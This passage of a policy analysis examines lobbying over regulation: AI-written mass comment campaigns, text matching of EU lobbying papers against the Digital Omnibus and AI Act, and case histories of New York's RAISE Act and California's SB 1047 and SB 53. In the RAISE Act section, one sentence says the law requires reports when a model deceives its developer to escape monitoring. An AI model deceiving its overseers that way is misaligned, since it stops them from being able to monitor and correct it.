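The FCC repealed the rules that December by three votes to two. Its chairman had supported repeal before the comments arrived, so the comments probably didn't decide the outcome, but they made it harder to learn what the public wanted. The campaign's organisers had hoped that a large number of comments would give the chairman political cover, which they could do even if no official read them.

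### Campaigns that use AI

The broadband campaign's letters were repetitive, which helped investigators find them, but language models can make every letter different. In one experiment, legislators answered letters written by an early model almost as often as letters written by students. Campaigners now sell AI tools for writing such letters.

In June 2025, the air pollution agency for the Los Angeles area voted on fees for gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but this time it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

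Agency staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written the emails. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. It is also unclear who paid for the campaign or how it used AI. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database.

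People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Seven members voted against the rules, and two of them changing sides would have reversed the result. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any such rules, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and many people at the meeting complained about the cost. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate.

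A similar but much smaller campaign took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent at least 85 letters about a rule to phase out gas water heaters. In spring 2026 the air district's staff recommended a one-year delay. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron had given the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council was campaigning against the rule. The council did not say what the money was for.

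Suspicious comments don't always come from AI. In October 2026 New Mexico's attorney general reviewed 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. About 60 per cent contained the same letter in support, and residents had complained that their names appeared on such letters without permission. The review did not attribute the letters to AI. About 4,700 other comments, most of them opposed, came from 17 internet addresses. The attorney general warned that his review does not establish who was responsible or what they intended (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*).

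### Whether cheap text helps smaller groups

A small group can now use a model to write a long technical comment in an afternoon. This could narrow the gap in lobbying capacity, because detailed comments seem to influence agencies more than form letters do. Models can also help with reading. Fan and Yao suggest that civil society groups could use tools like theirs to search a long draft for the deadlines, thresholds and exemptions that matter to them. The safety group's engineer, who needed six months to read the companies' comments, could have a summary the same day and spend her time checking the important claims.

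Other parts of a campaign remain expensive. CiviClick's client paid for access to a database of residents as well as for text, and a developer's private test results give it evidence that its critics cannot get from a model. If every company starts sending 4,000 pages instead of 400, the agency's staff will need models to read them and, like legislators, may rely more on the people they meet.

Agencies are also likely to restrict comments if they receive too many to handle. In Ireland, the office that hears appeals over access to environmental information stopped accepting them by email in 2026, after officials complained about long AI-written submissions that contained errors and irrelevant references. People must now appeal through a web form or by post. Officials worried that this would make appealing harder for people with disabilities or little technical skill, according to TheStory.ie's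 *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026).

No published study appears to have measured whether AI-written comments change the balance between companies and their critics. The effect probably depends on who makes the decision. Members of the Los Angeles board, who are elected politicians or appointees, may take 20,000 emails as a sign of public anger. Federal officials have to base a rule on facts and law, so copies of an opinion should have little influence. A small group writing to a federal agency would do better to use a model to analyse one important clause than to send thousands of letters.

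## Comparing lobbying papers with the text of EU digital laws

Like US agency rules, EU laws leave a public record of what groups asked for and what they got. The European Commission publishes a proposal, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the national governments) amend before agreeing on a final text. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups publish position papers during this process.

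Researchers collect lobbying papers, match each request to an amendment or article on the same point, and score the overlap. They may count identical words, use software to estimate how similar the meanings are, or judge by hand whether the group got what it wanted. Hand scoring measures preference attainment, so, like the studies of agency rules, it cannot prove influence.

### One pair of texts

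One change in the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have narrowed the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares this change with a request from DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include all the Big Tech companies. Both texts concern pseudonymised data, in which codes replace people's names.

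DigitalEurope wanted the law to state that "pseudonymised data is not personal data when recipients cannot reasonably re-identify individuals". Under the Commission's draft, information about someone "shall not be personal for a given entity where that entity cannot identify" them.

The two quoted passages contain 20 different words and share only "not", "personal" and "cannot". A program that looks for copied wording would give them a low similarity score, yet they express nearly the same rule. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to an AI company, the records might not count as personal data under either text when the company holds them, although the hospital could still identify every patient.

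DigitalEurope may have persuaded the Commission, but there are other possible explanations for the match. Both texts may draw on the same source. The GDPR's preamble has referred since 2016 to the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, and in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. Privacy lawyers had also debated the idea for years, so the Commission's staff could have reached it without reading a lobbying paper. Or an official who already wanted to reduce companies' costs may have picked a request from the paper that helped them do so, as in the legislative subsidy model.

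Dated drafts and emails could help distinguish between these explanations. If a sentence first appeared in a draft a week after a lobbyist emailed it to the official in charge, the case for influence would be much stronger.

### Copied amendments to the GDPR

The method became widely known in 2013, when the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems and a group of journalists launched a website called LobbyPlag. They compared amendments to the draft GDPR with papers from companies such as Amazon and eBay, and found passages that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had copied word for word. About a quarter of one British MEP's early amendments contained copied text. Some other MEPs had copied from privacy groups.

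Word-for-word copying is good evidence of where an amendment came from. It is weaker evidence of what shaped the final law, because MEPs tabled nearly 4,000 amendments to the GDPR and most of them failed. The maximum fine even rose during the negotiations, from 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the Commission's draft to 4 per cent in the 2016 law.

In *The MNC-Coalition Paradox* (2019), the political scientists Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman ask why American technology companies lost influence after early success. A few months after LobbyPlag appeared, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Public attention rose, and being American became a disadvantage in lobbying on privacy. This fits the theory of quiet politics, which holds that business has less influence once voters start to care about an issue.

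GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* scores more than 1,000 amendments to the current GDPR proposals by whether they would raise or lower privacy protection. By its count, members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, proposed 248 amendments that would lower protection and 24 that would raise it. Members of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats proposed 25 that would lower it and 37 that would raise it. The scores show what MEPs want but not where they got the idea, and a rater who cares mainly about privacy may count a harmless simplification as lowering protection.

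### Matching papers by computer

LobbyPlag's comparison covered one law. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of comparison for the whole 2014–2019 parliamentary term. They downloaded documents from the websites of trade associations, unions and campaign groups, and identified 48,970 position papers from 2,558 organisations. They compared these with 51,432 speeches and about 89,000 amendments.

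An amendment is often too short to compare directly with a position paper. For example, it might only change "shall" to "should", which turns a requirement into a recommendation. The researchers therefore gave a language model the old and new wording and had it write the sentence that a lobbyist seeking the change might put in a position paper. They then converted this sentence and summaries of the real papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close the lists were.

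Texts on the same subject can score highly for similarity even when they disagree. One speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending data to the United States, scored 0.904 when compared with a paper urging the Commission to reject it. A speech and a paper that both supported a European pension product scored 0.916. The researchers added a second model to filter out probable contradictions.

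No list of true cases of influence exists, so Suresh and colleagues tested their scores against records of which MEPs and organisations had retweeted each other or met. Given one pair of an MEP and an organisation with a recorded meeting and one without, the best method ranked the pair with the meeting higher 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But multiplying the number of papers an organisation published by the number of amendments an MEP proposed achieved 72 per cent, so the content of the texts added only a little. It added more in the test on retweets, where the best method achieved 76 per cent and multiplication achieved 65 per cent.

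Even a fairly accurate method produces many false leads when true links are rare. At the threshold the researchers chose, the method found about a third of the retweet links and flagged 5 per cent of the other pairs. There were about 1.1 million possible pairs and only 8,754 retweet links. If those rates apply to all the pairs, roughly 19 out of 20 flagged pairs had no retweet link, although some of them may still have shared a view. The researchers warn that a match indicates similar opinions and that anyone alleging influence needs to investigate further. Their data also leave out individual companies, which rarely publish their own position papers.

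### What organisations wanted from the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as credit scoring. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to a public consultation held in 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the Act. Every type of organisation expressed concerns about AI and supported some mandatory rules. Businesses worried less about the harms than campaign groups, research institutes and unions did, and preferred laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, where companies had most to lose.

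These results show what organisations wanted but not which of them got it. They also predate ChatGPT, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can write essays or computer programs and which other companies use to build products. These models became the most disputed part of the negotiations.

*Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The final AI Act does not treat them as automatically high-risk. A simple comparison would count this as a success for OpenAI, although Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments and the Act instead gives general-purpose models their own set of duties. OpenAI's chief executive had also urged the US Senate to regulate AI a month before *Time*'s report. Tallberg and colleagues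 describe businesses in general as both calling for more regulation than existed and lobbying to reduce the burden of the Act.

In November 2023, shortly before the negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the most capable models and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France's leading AI developer, Mistral, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules, and one of Mistral's advisers was a former French digital minister. That makes company influence plausible, but the governments also had their own reason to protect firms they hoped would compete with American ones.

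The three governments did not get what they asked for. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by computing power, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

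### The code of practice and technical standards

The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024. Independent experts led the work, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts before the final version in July 2025.

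Campaign groups complained that model developers had separate workshops with the experts, while most other participants relied on large meetings and written comments. The AI Office had a practical reason to consult developers closely, since they would have to carry out the tests. The code was weakened between drafts when large-scale discrimination moved from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The final version still contained safety testing, incident reporting and, in many cases, outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Any single measure of how well industry did would have to average these different positions.

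Technical standards matter even more for high-risk systems. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, the law presumes that it complies with the corresponding duty. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes delays in producing these standards. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The briefing presents the code of practice as a comparable tool, but following the code does not bring the same legal presumption.

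Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half the members of the committee drafting the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. A company that would benefit from a later start date has little reason to hurry the work. But standards committees are often slow, and a corporate majority does not show that anyone delayed the work deliberately. Text matching is of limited use here because the committees do not publish their working drafts as parliaments do.

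### Eight changes in the Digital Omnibus

The missing standards became one of the main arguments for changing the AI Act, and the Commission included the change in the Digital Omnibus. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared eight of the package's proposals with industry papers. Seven closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their associations, according to The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group. The table shows the eight proposals and their status in early December 2026.

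| Commission proposal | Who had asked for something similar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of personal data | DigitalEurope, Microsoft | Not law; member states oppose it |
| Let companies refuse "abusive" requests for a person's own data | Google, German government | Not law |
| Make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent | DigitalEurope and CCIA, another technology association | Not law; member states accept it with safeguards |
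| Allow more fully automated decisions | Mainly insurers | Not law |
| Require consent for fewer cookies | Google, Microsoft | Not law; member states support more exemptions |
| End public registration of AI systems that companies themselves judge not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, another technology association | Rejected; a simpler registration remains |
| Delay the duties for high-risk AI | DigitalEurope, CCIA, Meta | Adopted with fixed dates |
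| Allow more use of sensitive data to detect bias in AI | Google and ITI, another technology association | Adopted under strict conditions |

The matches vary in strength. Dot Europe's request on registration was almost exactly what the Commission proposed. On access to personal data, Google wanted to let companies refuse requests that would take disproportionate effort to answer. The Commission proposed letting them refuse if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Both would make refusal easier, but only Google's version could let a company refuse a time-consuming request from someone with an honest privacy concern.

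Automated decisions appear to be the exception among the eight. The GDPR generally prevents a company from leaving an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan, entirely to a machine. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl conclude that insurers' lobbying was mainly responsible for the proposal to relax this rule, although technology companies would also benefit. Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, had argued that the rule should give people a right to object instead of banning such decisions in advance. This finding makes the groups' analysis more credible, because they were looking for the influence of Big Tech.

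Even so, seven matches out of eight does not show how often companies' requests succeeded, because the groups began with changes the Commission had proposed and then looked for similar requests. If technology companies had made 70 separate requests and only these seven appeared in the proposal, their success rate would be 10 per cent. A fair comparison would start with every request from every side, including consumer and privacy groups, and check how many from each side the Commission accepted.

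The Good Lobby also objects that the Commission skipped public consultations and impact assessments. There was some consultation, since several of the industry papers in the analysis are replies to a Commission call for evidence. But without a full impact assessment, outsiders have less evidence to check the Commission's reasons against.

### What the EU adopted

The EU separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the package and adopted them first. Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start.

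The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the duties on high-risk AI. For listed uses such as credit scoring, the start date moves 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, it moves a year, to 2 August 2028. The effect can last longer than the delay itself, because a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can usually keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly.

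Whether a lobbying request counts as successful depends on how precisely a researcher records it. CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for the duties to start at least 12 months after standards or guidance became available. The Commission's proposal also linked the start to the standards, with a final deadline of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to the leasing association Leaseurope. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) notes that the final text replaced this link with fixed delays. For the listed uses, the proposed deadline became the start date. Companies got a long delay, but they will have less than the 12 months they wanted for any standard published after 2 December 2026. A researcher who recorded the request as "delay" would count a success, while one who recorded it as "12 months after the standards" would probably count a failure.

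Industry's requests on the other two AI Act changes had mixed results. The European Parliament and Council of the EU kept the registration duty because they considered it crucial for public accountability, though companies will have to submit less information. They extended permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to developers and users of all AI systems. The use must be "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias, other data must be inadequate, and companies must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

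A score based only on the campaign groups' eight proposals would leave out the law's other changes. The law weakens a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, and takes machinery out of most of the Act, leaving the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. It also tightens regulation by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and by giving the AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models.

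The GDPR changes have made less progress. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the states had opposed the narrower definition since February, with support from the EU's data protection authorities. DigitalEurope's request closely matched the proposal but has so far failed.

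The member states were more generous on AI training, which they would allow with safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes this as weakening data protection, and the privacy group noyb (2026) complains of "massive loopholes for AI". The Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv also objects, saying in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states' position moves in the wrong direction. Privacy advocates and business both have a reason to complain while they can still win more, so their complaints do not show that the compromise is fair. Parliament has yet to agree on its own position, and a split within the EPP has paused its talks, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*.

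### Explanations besides lobbying

The official reason for the EU's AI delay, given by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, is that standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing which tests were good enough. The missed deadlines support this account, but they do not explain why the delay should be 16 months.

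Worries about competitiveness go further back. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presented the whole package as a way to save companies €5 billion by 2029. Some legal scholars think it should have done more. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes to the AI Act mostly cosmetic and argues that the Act still regulates high-risk systems too heavily. Someone who shares that view could want a weaker law without having been lobbied.

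National governments also wanted changes. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act in June 2025, and Germany sent the Commission proposals for relaxing the GDPR. But governments can pass on companies' requests. Google had lobbied the German government to limit people's access to their own data, so a German proposal may contain an industry idea even if no company raised it in Brussels.

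The US government also applied pressure. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe a year-long campaign by the Trump administration and technology companies to delay the AI Act. When a government and its largest companies ask for the same thing, a comparison of texts cannot show which of them influenced the Commission, or whether either did.

These explanations fit some changes better than others. Unfinished standards are a good reason to delay the high-risk duties, but not to stop registering systems that companies themselves have exempted, because registration does not depend on the standards. The proposal to end registration, which Parliament and the member states rejected, is therefore better evidence of industry influence than the delay is.

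## Case histories of state AI safety laws in the United States

When a law matches an industry request, a detailed history of the text can help explain why. Political scientists call this method process tracing. The researcher dates each change to the text, identifies who asked for it, and considers whether it would have happened anyway. Dates can rule out an explanation. If legislators deleted a clause in May and a company first objected to it in October, the objection did not cause the deletion. Deciding whether a change would have happened anyway is always a judgement, because researchers cannot observe what the same legislature would have done without the lobbying.

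### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill about frontier AI developers. According to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Bores sent the companies an early draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, and some replied in detail. He says that venture capital groups in California declined to discuss the wording and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

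The first public version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March 2025, required an annual independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. A developer could be fined up to 5 per cent of what it had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first offence. The bill the legislature passed in June dropped the audit and the employee protections, and set that maximum fine at $10 million. This raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million on this computing power and lowered it for those that had spent more.

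Legislators removed the audit requirement from New York's frontier AI bill before it reached Governor Kathy Hochul, since the State Senate's June 2025 text does not contain one. Several accounts give the wrong date for the removal. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the audit among the duties that disappeared in 2026, after Hochul had negotiated changes. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributes the removal to industry opposition but does not say who objected.

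The June bill still had some strong provisions. It required developers to publish a safety plan, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain kinds of misuse or by crimes the model commits autonomously.

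A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill that passed in June. She can also sign it on condition that legislators later pass "chapter amendments", a second bill that changes the first. The governor and the sponsors negotiate these amendments in private, and the sponsors are in a weak position because she can veto the bill if they refuse.

Opponents of the RAISE Act used the extra six months to campaign against it. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting residents to post on social media and sign petitions. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, and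 its Google advertisements about the act appeared more than six million times. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the act, and a super PAC attacked Bores, who was running for Congress.

The bill had many supporters, and they had some money too. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators backed the bill, and that polls put public support at 84 per cent. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election, and the guests included AI experts and software engineers. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from the president of Tech:NYC, an industry group that had lobbied against the bill.

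In December, Hochul replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, a California law, almost word for word. Lapowsky reported this in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had read the draft. The draft had no ban on releasing dangerous models and capped fines at $1 million. One of the sources described Hochul's message to legislators as "Take it or leave it."

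The legislators won back some provisions. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, but the compromise kept New York's 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours would start when a company had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, even if it was not yet certain. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that safety plans would have to describe in detail how a company handles each risk, and that the state would create an office to oversee the law. Repeat offences could bring fines of $3 million, although Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

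She signed the June bill on 19 December 2025, with a memo that called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". The legislature passed those changes early in 2026, and she signed them on 27 March. The table compares three versions of the act on each of the seven ways of weakening a rule.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs | The same | Main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
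| Duties | Safety plan, incident reports, release ban, audit, employee protections | No audit or employee protections | No release ban; new risk summaries and ownership disclosures |
| Trigger for an incident report | Evidence of increased risk | Evidence of increased risk, or actual critical harm | In most cases, actual death, injury or major damage |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, through fines or court orders | The same | Attorney general, through fines; a new office writes rules |
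| Maximum fine, first and later offences | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |
| Override | No effect where federal law preempts it | No clause | Developers may follow approved federal reporting rules instead |

The change in what triggers a report may matter more than the fines. Suppose hackers steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and could use them to remove its safeguards. Under the June bill, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, the theft is reportable only if it results in death or injury. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to escape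 monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. San Francisco Public Press therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the new rule as documentation after a disaster.

The revenue threshold exempts well-funded companies that have little to sell yet. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in Safe Superintelligence and so had a financial interest in this change, but that does not prove that Andreessen Horowitz's campaign caused it.

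Other amendments made the law stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also pay for the new office, which can add reporting requirements. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic information and report incidents, which the June bill did not require, but the attorney general can fine only large developers.

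### How much the campaign explains

The evidence that industry influenced Hochul's changes to the bill is fairly good. AI companies and start-ups had urged her to bring it closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and she then proposed almost exactly that. Gounardes says he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul, but this is a guess about her motives. Hochul's spokesperson said donations have no effect on government decisions.

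Lapowsky's sources also said the draft went further than Tech:NYC had wanted. In talks with legislators, the group had indicated that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Tech:NYC declined to comment. The sources thought the draft weakened the bill, so they had no obvious reason to make industry look moderate, although they may have wanted to make the governor look extreme. If they are right, Hochul's office was not simply copying Tech:NYC's demands.

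This is weaker evidence against industry influence in general, since other companies wanted New York's law to match SB 53. A governor who adopts another state's entire law also adopts every concession in it, including some that perhaps nobody in New York requested.

Hochul may have had other reasons. The largest developers already had to obey California's SB 53, and two matching laws would be easier to follow than two different ones. President Trump was also preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which he signed on 11 December. A copy of California's law may have looked safer to her than a stricter law that only New York had.

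Governor Hochul would probably have asked for some amendments even without the campaign, as New York governors often do. The campaign may have made her less willing to compromise, and Gounardes confirms that her office insisted on California's approach. But without SB 53 she would have had no ready-made replacement, so the earlier lobbying in California may have affected New York's law as much as anything that happened in Albany.

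The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funded much of the detailed reporting on these bills. It publishes Transformer and paid for the San Francisco Public Press article, and some of its donors also support AI safety groups. The bill texts confirm most of what the two outlets report about the changes, but the outlets' accounts of motives deserve more caution.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Like the June version of the RAISE Act, it would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

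Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is unusually easy to trace. In July 2024 the company wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he changed it. Its requests included dropping a proposed new state agency and stopping the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Amendments in August removed the agency and limited such lawsuits to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. They also removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Wiener credited Anthropic with several of the changes. The company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

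There is strong evidence that a company weakened a safety bill, because the request came before the change, the texts match and the sponsor named the source. The amendments probably also helped the bill pass, although OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

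Some of the bill's best-known critics were academics. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. She expected developers to stop sharing models as a result, which would most hurt university researchers, who cannot afford to train their own. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, wanted the state to regulate products that use AI instead. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill.

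Open-source developers had a more practical objection. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and the developer cannot take them back. Amendments partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control and by making anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying a covered model responsible for the new version. But a developer still had to decide before publication whether others could make its model dangerous, and a cautious lawyer might always advise against publishing.

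These objections overlapped with industry's but did not depend on ties to it. Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, but a professor with no start-up could have made the same argument. The bill also had organised support from outside the legislature. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and asked a group of experts that included Li to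 help develop them.

Newsom's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it also leaves out small models. Newsom may have minded the threshold less when the duties were lighter. If so, he probably cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models the law covered, and on that point he agreed with the companies.

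### What California kept in SB 53

Wiener based SB 53 on the report by Newsom's experts, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but it does not ban the release of dangerous models.

San Francisco Public Press found that late amendments to SB 53 cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and removed independent audits. The amendments followed complaints from technology lobbyists, which is consistent with industry influence, but nobody outside the negotiations can match each change to a request. Wiener did not respond to a request for records of his contacts with companies, and legislative officials refused to release them under an exemption in the state's open-records law.

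Even a supporter of the bill may have asked for some of the cuts. Anthropic, the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, spent $200,000 lobbying on it. Wiener also needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill, so he may have offered some concessions that no lobbyist had demanded.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as whom to hire. Because it applied to many ordinary employers and lenders, it had a much wider range of opponents than a law about a few frontier developers. Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect.

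Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Reed Smith's *Colorado AI Act Delayed* (2025) describes four rival amendments that legislators considered in a special session in August 2025. They only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced the act.

The replacement drops the original law's duty of care and its requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. People can correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, ask for a human review. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries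 most likely to use such systems are exempt. The new law is stricter in one respect, since it requires the attorney general to write detailed rules, which was optional before. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this was due to lobbying. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the replacement to scrutiny from the federal government and from Polis, who had also supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. Given those views, Polis might have wanted a narrower law regardless of lobbying. State Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original act and its replacement, so he may have decided that a narrower law was better than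 further delays.

The delays helped the act's opponents. A law that has taken effect is usually hard to repeal, partly because companies have already paid to comply and the public may have begun to benefit. No company ever had to comply with Colorado's original act, so its supporters had no evidence of benefits to cite, though its critics also could not show that it had done any damage.

### Why Illinois added audits

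In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires independent audits. California and New York had both dropped audit requirements from their bills before they became law. The Illinois act resembles those laws in most other respects, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
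|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
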